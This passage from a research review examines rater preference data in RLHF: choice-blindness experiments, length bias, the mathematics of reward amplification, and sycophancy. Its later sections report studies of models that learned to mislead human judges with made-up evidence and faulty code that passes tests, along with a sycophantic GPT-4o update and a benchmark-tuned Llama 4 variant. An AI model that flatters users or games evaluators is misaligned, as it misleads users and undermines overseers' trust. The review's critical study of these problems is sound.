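In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected more choices per person but from far fewer people. They surveyed 60 readers about their reading habits, favourite genres and reasons for reading, and asked how important they found twelve qualities, such as an original style or a gripping plot. Each reader then chose the passage they preferred in each of 100 pairs. The passages came from fiction and poetry and were about 150 words long. Language models had written at least one passage in 30% of the pairs. The choices were about literary taste, so they are not evidence of how readers weigh factual accuracy.

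The main result seems to favour choices over surveys, but the accuracy reported for choices is inflated. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the remaining ten with 75.8% accuracy, while models that used survey answers managed about 50 to 63%. The researchers trained the first model in ten rounds, tested it on those ten choices after each round, and kept the best result. Guessing at random in every round would give an average best score of 74%. Successive rounds of training give more similar answers than random guesses do, so the inflation is smaller than this, but it could still be large.

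A simpler method gives a fairer comparison because the researchers did not select its best round. It predicted about 62% of a reader's choices from their other choices, and the best method that used survey answers did equally well.

It is also unclear how much the survey answers contributed to that 62%. Without any information about the readers, a language model predicted the majority choice of three readers about 68% of the time. The readers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance (0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). By a rough calculation, the model would have predicted a single reader's choices about 60% of the time, so the survey may have added only a few percentage points.

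Chung and colleagues suggest that the survey may have missed important qualities, that 60 readers may be too few, or that people's stated tastes may contradict their choices. Their results do not distinguish between these explanations. The survey of reading tastes predicted choices poorly, but a person's previous choices may not predict later ones much better.

### The PRISM participants two years later

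Changes in people's preferences over time seem unlikely to explain much of the gap between their stated priorities and their ratings. In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants to take part in a follow-up study, *PRISM-X*, and 530 returned. When shown the instructions for AI that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that the instructions still reflected their preferences, although the share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%. People may be inclined to agree with their own words, but fewer than half edited them when given the chance, and the edits were small on average.

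Each participant then talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a version of Meta's Llama with no further training. The researchers had trained a second version on the ratings of all PRISM participants, and a third on the same ratings with an adjustment for each individual. The fourth model's instructions included a description of the participant. For some participants, the description gave only demographic facts, such as age and employment. For others, it also included a profile that GPT-4o had written from their stated preferences, past conversations and ratings.

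Participants chose the opening response from the individually trained model 31.8% of the time, from the model trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, from the untrained version 22.0%, and from the version given a description of the participant 17.7%. Describing the participant to the model appeared to make its responses less popular.

Most of that effect may have been due to length. The model's opening responses averaged 262 characters with a description and 306 without one. Across all opening responses, each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. By this estimate, a response 44 characters shorter should have 0.82 times the odds of being chosen, close to the observed 0.80.

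The model's average rating also depended on what the description contained. It was 52 out of 100 with demographic facts alone and 59 with a written profile, about the same as for the untrained version. The profile combined stated preferences with past ratings and demographic facts, so this result doesn't isolate what stated preferences add. Kirk and colleagues also caution that they used small models, and that more capable ones may make better use of a description.

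Training on an individual's own ratings had only a small advantage over training on everyone's. After full conversations, participants rated the individually trained model 1.5 points higher on average. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* also found small gains from personal information. In this study, participants judged new responses, so the small gain is not just a result of trying to predict old ratings.

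Kirk and colleagues also had a language model score the responses for specificity (concrete content suited to the request rather than platitudes), sycophancy, relationship-seeking and willingness to take a clear position. After they controlled for length, specificity had the strongest association with ratings. Each additional point on a ten-point scale went with a rating 4.9 points higher. This fits the view that longer responses appeal partly because they contain more useful information.

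Sycophancy came second, at 2.3 points. PRISM had not asked participants whether they wanted a model to flatter them and avoid disagreement, so their measured liking for sycophantic responses cannot be compared with a stated priority. Correctness was not among the four traits, so *PRISM-X*, like the earlier analysis of PRISM, cannot show how much accuracy mattered to people who had said it was important.

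## Reasons raters write for individual choices

PRISM participants explained their choices by rating a fixed list of attributes. Many other raters explain theirs in their own words, just after choosing. There are three ways such a written rationale can fail to record why the rater chose one response over another.

A rationale is false if it names something that played no part in the choice, and incomplete if it names a real factor but omits another that mattered. A rater may also report their reasons truthfully but be wrong about the response. In the JavaScript comparison, one rater praised Response 1 for following the instruction accurately, although the program contained a mistake. If the rater missed the mistake and chose Response 1 because it seemed to follow the instruction accurately, the rationale gives the real reason for the choice, even though its claim about the code is wrong.

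These failures can produce the same written reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but they cited differences between the pairs, and nobody mentioned position. The rightmost pair may have looked better to them, in which case they honestly reported a mistaken perception, or position may have decided their choice and they made up the differences afterwards.

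### Explaining a choice one did not make

Researchers can expose some false reasons by asking people to explain a choice they never made. Psychologists first tried this with photographs of faces, secretly replacing the face a person had chosen with the one they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and the psychologists called this failure choice blindness.

Wu adapted the method to AI responses. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference labels from the AI company Anthropic. After half of their choices, they had to justify the choice in writing on a new page that showed only one response, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Four times per person, or 200 times in total, the page showed the response they had rejected. Language models then sorted the justifications by which response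 each one described, and Wu checked the results by hand.

| What the justification described | Swaps | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response the rater had chosen | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| The response the rater had rejected | 42 | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
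| Neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

Both responses in one pair explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. A rater chose the one explaining that Venus shines in the morning sky and came to be associated with the Devil. The next page showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The rater praised its "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness. The first response doesn't contain that claim, so it can't be why the rater chose that response, though the more general reason, that the response seemed accurate, may still be true.

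Raters failed to report 91% of the swaps, but a smaller share of their reasons was clearly false. Of the 111 justifications that described one response in particular without reporting the swap, 69 (62%) described the response the rater had chosen, although it was no longer on the screen. These raters were probably writing from memory and barely looking at the page. The other 42 described the rejected response and are the clear cases of false reasons, though that number is uncertain because a second review of this group reclassified 13 justifications.

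Of the 39 raters who never reported a swap, nine had noticed it and described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have stayed silent because they took it for a technical fault or didn't want to make trouble in a paid task. Wu argues that this doesn't matter to developers, because a rater who notices and stays silent produces the same data as one who doesn't notice. But nobody swaps the responses in an ordinary rating task, and a rater who defends the wrong response on the next page hasn't changed the choice they already made. The experiment is therefore better evidence about rationales than about preference labels.

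Its conditions also made swaps easy to miss. Raters could not see the responses side by side while they wrote their reasons. In NVIDIA's 2024 dataset, by contrast, almost 98% of the rationales mention both responses. The texts were short and unfamiliar, and the raters may not have had strong views about them. Their choices matched the original labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sample was small, and Wu acknowledges that professional raters may differ from crowdworkers.

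Raters' justifications for swaps they did not report were as long as their genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a developer could not use length or writing time to filter out the false ones.

Wu also told 15 language models acting as judges that they had preferred the response they had rejected. When their original reasons were still in the conversation, nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials. When the models had given a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also accepted the statement significantly more often. Six models almost never accepted it in either condition. Some models apparently needed their written reasons to detect the error, and Wu's human raters had not yet written any when the swap occurred.

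### Random labels and length

In another experiment, Wu tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model by training models on the Anthropic data after randomly flipping between 0 and 50% of the labels. At 50%, the labels contain no information about what raters liked.

The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 when Wu flipped 10% or 20% of them, and to 0.29 at 30%. At 50% it fell to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which considers only the order of the scores, peaked at 0.39. Wu's main text compares the 0.16 with the 0.39, which is misleading about how much the relationship grew because they are different measures.

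A model trained on random labels still ranked responses partly by length. Random labels are unrelated to length, so this tendency must have come from the language model that Wu started with or from the training process. A reward model can therefore score long responses higher even if its raters did not prefer them.

When Wu flipped 10% of the labels, the smaller of the two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on held-out labels, the usual test. But the average difference between its scores for preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were flipped. For the larger model, the difference halved at about 33%. The swap experiment did not measure how many labels were wrong, so it can't show how close real datasets come to these levels.

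### What raters mention

The rationales in NVIDIA's datasets show which criteria raters name when nobody deceives them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues chose keywords for each of the five attributes that raters had scored in the 2024 dataset, such as "accurate", "missing" and "information" for correctness, and "concise", "longer" and "detailed" for verbosity. They counted the rationales that contained these words, and also asked a language model whether each rationale discussed the attribute. Wang, Zeng and colleagues later used the same keywords to count rationales in the newer dataset and recount those in the older one.

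| Attribute | 2024 data, first keyword count | 2024 data, second keyword count | 2024 data, language model | Newer data, keyword count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 12.9% | 67.7% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 66.5% | 30.3% | 49.5% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 46.5% | 23.6% | 31.2% |
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 39.2% | 77.5% | 16.5% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 9.2% |

The two keyword counts of the 2024 data use the same words, but the second is five times as high for correctness. The second seems to cover all 24,698 rationales and the first only one per pair, but this could hardly explain such a large gap. The language model's figure suggests that the second count is more accurate for correctness. But for coherence and verbosity, the second count is about twice the language model's figure, perhaps because words such as "relevant", "direct" and "detail" have many uses. Any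 single percentage from these tables is therefore very rough.

"Correctness" is also much broader than factual accuracy here. The keywords include "complete" and "informative", and the question to the language model covered completeness. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues asked about narrower qualities, the language model classified 63.7% of rationales as discussing how informative the responses were, but only 16.0% as discussing how truthful they were. Many raters who seem to be writing about accuracy are therefore writing about how much a response contains. A rater who prefers the longer response because it covers more, and calls it "more complete", has explained the choice well, but an analyst might conclude that the rater said correctness and rewarded length.

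Raters also mention length often enough to suggest that they notice it. Almost a third of the newer rationales contain a word for brevity or detail. But the count combines words like "concise" and "thorough", so it can't show whether raters were praising short responses or long ones.

The instructions also affect what raters mention. Under the newer guidelines, rationales should be at most 50 words, and the average rationale is less than half as long as in the 2024 data. The shorter length alone would reduce the share of rationales that mention any given attribute. In comparisons of code, 38.0% of rationales contain a verbosity word, compared with 31.3% for general requests. Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute this difference to guidelines under which raters had to check whether the code had enough comments.

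Raters' explanations also depend on whether they are asked to compare responses or rate them separately. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people who ranked two responses described differences between them, for example that one sounded slightly unnatural, while people who rated each response separately mostly explained why it was good, sometimes noting only that it had followed the instruction. A quality that both responses share may therefore appear in explanations of ratings but not of rankings, even if raters care about it equally. In either case, a rater who has only a sentence or two will leave something out.

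### Experts' reasons for preferring long answers

Longer justifications from specialists explain their choices more fully. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields, such as biology, law and history, to compare answers to questions from Reddit forums. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph justifying their choice. The researchers analysed 50 of these justifications and 50 by crowdworkers who had judged answers from WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that searched the web. For each justification, they recorded which aspects of the answers the rater mentioned and which had decided the choice.

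Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. One expert rejected an answer because it wrongly said that blood thinners break up clots. Experts also cited completeness as decisive 12 times, compared with 6 for crowdworkers. Crowdworkers were more likely to cite conciseness or specific detail. Xu and colleagues think this is partly because people without specialist knowledge can judge these qualities more easily. The two groups judged different questions, which could explain some of the difference.

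Experts mentioned factuality more than any other aspect, but in both groups ease of understanding most often decided the choice. Counting mentions, as NVIDIA did, would not show this difference. It would also treat a passing remark that both answers were accurate as evidence that accuracy mattered to the choice.

Xu and colleagues' data also allow a rough comparison between the reasons experts gave and a measured driver of their choices, answer length. Among the automatic methods they tested for predicting preferences, picking the longer answer matched the experts' choice in 68% of 129 pairs, which is high given that the experts agreed with one another only 80% of the time. Length may have been a proxy for completeness, which the experts did mention. History questions probably contributed to the result, because the human answers there averaged 356 words, much longer than the model's, and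 experts preferred the human answers 75.6% of the time.

Crowdworkers chose the longer answer in only 52% of comparisons between a human's answer and WebGPT's, the kind of comparison from which the 50 justifications came. They often gave conciseness as a decisive reason, but overall they favoured neither short nor long answers. Conciseness may have decided some choices and detail others. To check this, Xu and colleagues would have had to compare each person's reason with the lengths of the two answers.

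The experts' reasons were usually specific. In another test, the researchers removed the references to "Answer A" and "Answer B" from the justifications and asked language models to restore them. The best model restored 76% of the references in the experts' justifications and 65% in the crowdworkers'. These figures fell to 28% and 40% when the researchers switched the two answers, so the model was evidently using the content of the justifications. Many justifications therefore fit one answer much better than the other and were not just generic praise, though they could still be false or incomplete.

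### Comparing mentions with weights

How often raters name a criterion is a poor measure of how much weight they give it, even when every reason they write is true. The rater in the earlier example who put accuracy first could truthfully give it as the deciding reason in only 10 of 100 pairs. In the other 90, an honest rationale would often have to mention length, so someone counting mentions would conclude that the rater cared more about length.

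NVIDIA's raters mention correctness more often than length in their reasons. This agrees with the best estimates from elsewhere of how much each affects preferences, since accuracy had a larger effect than length in the large analysis of Arena votes. But Arena's voters wrote no reasons, and nobody appears to have estimated how much checked accuracy and length each affect NVIDIA's labels. The agreement could therefore be a coincidence, because the reasons and the estimates come from different groups of people. PRISM has both labels and reasons from the same people, but no check of whether the responses were correct.

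Movva and colleagues report that the features they found in preference data match explanations written by raters, which suggests that raters notice at least some of what predicts their choices. A fuller comparison would also show which strong predictors raters leave out, and whether the reasons they give most often correspond to the features with the largest weights.

The data for such a comparison exist. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries, with written reasons for 44% of them, or roughly 100,000. The median rater made 67 comparisons (versus 19 in PRISM), enough to begin estimating individual weights. A researcher would still need to check how accurate the responses are. The organisers had people audit the written reasons for quality, which may have encouraged raters to write ones that sounded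 good.

Records of how raters read could add evidence that doesn't depend on what they write. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) estimated how long raters looked at each word. In one comparison of answers about flavouring beef patties, a rater lingered on the statement that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" and chose the response that contained it. The rater probably saw the strange claim, but the record doesn't show whether they liked it, ignored it or found the other response worse.

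### Whether there is a preference to explain

A rater who has no settled preference cannot describe one in a rationale. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some ratings are "non-attitudes", answers people give because someone asked, and that others reflect preferences people construct on the spot from whatever seems important at the time.

Researchers looked for people in PRISM who had rated the same response to the same message more than once, and found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

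These shares are weak evidence about preference labels in general. The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, and a model is most likely to give identical responses when the message is a greeting. Participants also rated responses alongside others, so different scores need not mean that the person's standards had changed. A plain greeting might deserve 100 next to a rude reply and 50 next to a warmer one.

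The stronger evidence concerns judgments of harm. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

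Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. Some of these verdicts would probably have changed even if Ghafouri and colleagues had removed raters at random, since one vote can decide a small group's verdict. But the less consistent half of raters also rated requests 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. The paper's abstract presents this difference as the change produced by filtering, but if the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

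The way people use the scale could also explain that shift, since those who rate nearly everything as very harmful have little room to contradict themselves and may look consistent for that reason. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves a reward model, and rating the harm of a request is a different task from choosing between two responses.

In 22% of the pairs that passed the first filter in NVIDIA's 2024 dataset, raters disagreed enough about which response was better that their average preference rounded to zero. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had required each rater to choose one response and justify the choice. Some raters probably had firm but opposite preferences. Others may have seen almost no difference and found a reason because the form required one. The rationales alone are not enough to tell these raters apart.

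## What happens when models are trained or ranked on these labels

A label affects training whether the rater had a firm preference, a slight one or none. If many raters slightly prefer longer answers, training can make the model write longer answers consistently.

### How a small weight grows

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training fits the frequencies of raters' choices as closely as the formula allows. In one dataset discussed below, people preferred the longer of two answers 55.7% of the time. As in the earlier example, a model trained to match that frequency would score the longer of two otherwise equal answers ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.229, higher.

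Developers then train the assistant to maximise its average score minus the penalty, mentioned earlier, for departing from the starting model. The penalty is a number λ times a measure of that departure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If training reached the best possible result, the probability of each response y would be

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, r(y) is its score, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dividing the formula for a long answer by the formula for a short one removes Z:

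odds of a long answer after training = odds before × e^(0.229/λ)

Suppose the starting model writes long and short answers equally often.

| Penalty λ | Odds multiplied by | Long answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 56% |
| 0.12 | 6.7 | 87% |
| 0.04 | 306 | 99.7% |

With λ at 1, the assistant writes long answers about as often as raters chose them. The two smaller values of λ come from an experiment described below. The table shows how quickly a slight preference can grow, but it is not a forecast, because real training stops short of this ideal result and real answers come in many lengths.

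A stronger preference for accuracy in the same labels would not prevent this. If accurate answers scored a full point higher, and accuracy and length were unrelated in the starting model's responses, the share of long answers would still reach 99.7%. Equally accurate answers would get the same reward for accuracy, so the longer one would still score higher.

Length may also change sooner than accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that under weak optimisation, the change in any behaviour is proportional to its covariance with the score across the starting model's responses. For a property that a response either has or lacks, and that is unrelated to the others, this gives

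change in share ≈ score gap × p × (1 − p) / λ

where p is how often the starting model's responses have the property. If the model writes a long answer half the time but gets a hard question right only 2% of the time, the share of long answers at first rises almost three times as fast as the share of correct ones, even though accuracy earns more than four times the reward. A model can easily write more, but it has few correct answers to learn from.

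Developers can also skip the training and use best-of-N sampling, where the model writes several answers and they keep the one the reward model scores highest. If the model writes long answers half the time and the answers are otherwise equal, eight samples include at least one long answer 99.6% of the time. A long answer then wins even if length raises the score only slightly.

### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from RLHF comes from length. They trained small Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT's labels came from people comparing answers, Stack's came from users' upvotes, and RLCD's were synthetic, created by prompting a model to write a better and a worse response to each request.

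The researchers grouped the answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the average score before and after training within each band. Any gain within a band cannot come from longer answers, except for small length differences inside the band.

| Dataset | Longer response preferred in the labels | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of the score gain within length bands |
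|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few length bands contained many of both. With a stronger penalty (0.12 instead of 0.04), the lengths overlapped more and the figure was 15%, though most of the gain still came from longer answers. These figures describe what raised the reward model's score, and some of the longer answers may have scored higher because they contained more information.

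Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary training. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The length-trained WebGPT answers averaged only 118 tokens, about half as many as after ordinary training. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but a win rate of just 48%. Training towards a length must therefore have changed the content too. They suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition and pushed the model to write more descriptive answers.

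The reward models depended on length much more than the labels did. On WebGPT, where raters only slightly favoured longer answers, the correlation between an answer's length and the reward model's score was 0.72. The reward model gave most pairs of answers nearly equal scores. When it strongly favoured one answer, rightly or wrongly, it usually chose the longer one, so it had apparently learned little besides length from these labels. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy on new labels fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing.

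Balancing worked much better on Stack. The trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and beat those from ordinary training 57% of the time. But on RLCD, the correlation with length hardly fell. Wu's experiment with random labels likewise suggests that some of a reward model's bias toward length can come from sources other than its raters.

Later work supports part of this account. NVIDIA's experiments with different parts of its data suggest that the imbalance in the labels matters. But Reber and colleagues' double-rewriting results suggest that a correlation such as 0.72 overstates how much reward models respond to length itself.

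Repeated training can add to the problem. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, studied methods in which a model writes new responses, the same model or a reward model labels them, and training continues on those labels. They used GPT-4o to infer which features, such as clarity or vividness, the trained models favoured. Over successive rounds, the mix of favoured features moved further from the initial mix. When they assigned features to new requests in the original proportions, the mix shifted less and answers lengthened less, although they had not designed the method to limit length. No human checks the labels in the later rounds, so a slight preference among raters can keep growing without any rater endorsing the result.

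### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a more serious concern than length because it can conflict directly with accuracy. To investigate its origin, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used a regression to predict the raters' choices from these features.

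The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same dataset. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors that raters would prefer a response, though not always the strongest, and being truthful also helped. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. The regression alone can't show whether raters favor truth or agreement when the two conflict.

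Sharma and colleagues wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. For each, they had a model write 4,096 responses that agreed with the user and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored this response above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs, so their errors reflect how convincing the responses were more than a wish for flattery.

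Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and fitted its feedback more closely to what users had said they liked. But best-of-N sampling from an earlier model produced responses that were less likely to repeat users' mistakes or adopt their wrong answers.

Shapira and colleagues' analysis can explain such mixed results, because the direction of change depends on how the reward model scores the responses to each prompt. They took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, generated 64 responses that went along with the user and 64 that did not, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and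 less common on the others. The responses were written under instructions to agree with the user or correct them, so the two sets may also have differed in tone or length.

A more recent analysis of the labels suggests that raters' preference for agreement is often reasonable. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade responses on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judge whether the user's claim was valid. When two responses differed on this scale, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, the dataset with raters from five countries described earlier.

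In HH-RLHF, raters preferred agreement by a margin of 14.5 percentage points when users made valid factual claims, but by only 3.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. On Arena, the preference was stronger for the invalid moral or interpersonal claims (23.4 points) than for the valid factual ones (14.2 points). Raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred less agreement with invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that raters generally want flattery.

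Their results don't contradict those of Sharma and colleagues, who estimated the effect of agreement with other features held constant. A modest preference could still do harm, since 59% is more than the 55.7% in the calculation above. A reward model trained mostly on examples where the user is right could learn to reward agreement even with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the labels to test this.

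### Approval without correctness

If people can't tell whether an answer is right, training on their approval might make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers from before and after such training. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to inspect and test it.

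| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence, such as statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain the students' mistakes.

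Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the model could rarely have learned to answer the story questions. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the program cut them off after fewer than 500. In 86 to 88% of cases, by GPT-4o's assessment, this removed the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

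Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Arena votes, this time with a newer model that reasoned step by step, and gave both that model and the reward model the full story. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward score rose. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since human judges often lack the full text too. Chandna and colleagues reply that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions this.

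The repeat covered only one of the three experiments and involved no human judges. The critique undermines the claim that ordinary training led Wen and colleagues' readers to approve more wrong answers, though they did approve more. The original result is better read as showing what happens when neither the model nor its reward can identify the right answer. A reward model trained on labels from raters who cannot check facts is in a similar position, but how often that happens in commercial training is unknown.

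### Two deployed models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

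This is good evidence that a developer used ordinary users' ratings in training and came to regard them as part of the problem. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed the model's use of memory and added fresher data. Memory is a plausible cause. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user before a request, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini, without further training. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't report asking users whether they wanted a more agreeable assistant, so the case provides little evidence of what they would have said they valued.

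The other case, also from April 2025, concerns ranking. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which was not the version people could download. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They changed their policy and released more than 2,000 of its contests. Willison (2025) quotes both Meta's announcement and the operators' statement on his software blog.

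The Decoder (2025) reports that the model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons in these contests. The downloadable version later ranked below several older models. The experimental version also did worse when Arena controlled for style and tone.

The case suggests that a developer can gain by adapting a model to voters' tastes. But Meta did not say what data or rewards it had used, and the two versions may have differed in more than style. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, an article on the German technology site heise, notes that it was unclear how much difference the customisation made and that Arena had not expressly forbidden it. Nobody published a comparison of the two versions' accuracy, so voters may have been choosing between equally accurate answers.

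### Rewards that do not come from raters

One reply to these concerns is that developers no longer rely on preference labels alone. They also use verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as running a program's tests, and rubrics, which are written criteria that a model judge applies. If the check is complete, a wrong answer fails however confident it sounds. Wen and colleagues found that models rewarded for true correctness became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

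An incomplete check can reward faulty answers, just as a rater can. In their main experiment, the programming reward came from two easy tests and used no preference labels, yet people still approved many more faulty programs after training. Adding a correctness reward to a preference score also doesn't remove the preference for longer answers among those that are equally correct.

Rubrics can contain preferences that their writers did not intend. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric included an instruction to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained a small Llama model on rubrics that emphasised the value and on others that emphasised its opposite. Inappropriate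 agreement was more common with the rubrics that emphasised the values, by 0.3 percentage points after ten training steps and by 3 points after 1,000.

The effect is small, and the researchers chose the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 random values, the effect went in both directions. A rubric also has an advantage over a set of labels, because a developer can read the sentence about avoiding corrections and delete it.

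OpenAI's account of its training process is the best public evidence that preference labels still matter. In 2025, its rewards covered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written guidelines and liked by users. The company did not publish how it weighted these rewards, so outsiders can't tell how much each one shaped the assistant's behaviour. Automatic checks are also of little use for many topics people discuss with these models, such as the values and controversial issues in PRISM's conversations.

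Users' preferences can also affect which model a company releases, whatever rewards it used in training. Before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI tried it on a small group of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between responses and how much they used it. The results suggested that users liked the update, so OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Choosing among candidate models in this way resembles best-of-N sampling, with whole models in place of single answers, so even a model trained entirely on verifiable rewards could be released because users liked its style.

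## Training reward models on raters' rationales

Preference labels leave out raters' reasons, so researchers have tried training reward models on rationales too. If a rater rejected a response because it contained an error, a model trained on the reason as well as the label might learn to detect errors instead of relying on length. Most attempts use a generative reward model, which outputs a rationale before its verdict.

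Developers can train a reward model to write the rater's rationale, compare the rationale with reasons the model generates itself, or use it to determine which features of a response may affect the score. Each method can succeed or fail in a case like the following. A user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. Response A correctly answers about 70 °C in one line. Response B gives 85 °C and adds a paragraph on how air pressure falls with altitude. The rater, who has not checked the figure, picks B "because it is more accurate".

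### Learning to write the reason

The simplest method treats the rationale as text to imitate. The model reads both responses, and training raises the probability of the rater's words and then of the rater's verdict. The penalty is

−log P(reason | responses) − log P(verdict | reason, responses)

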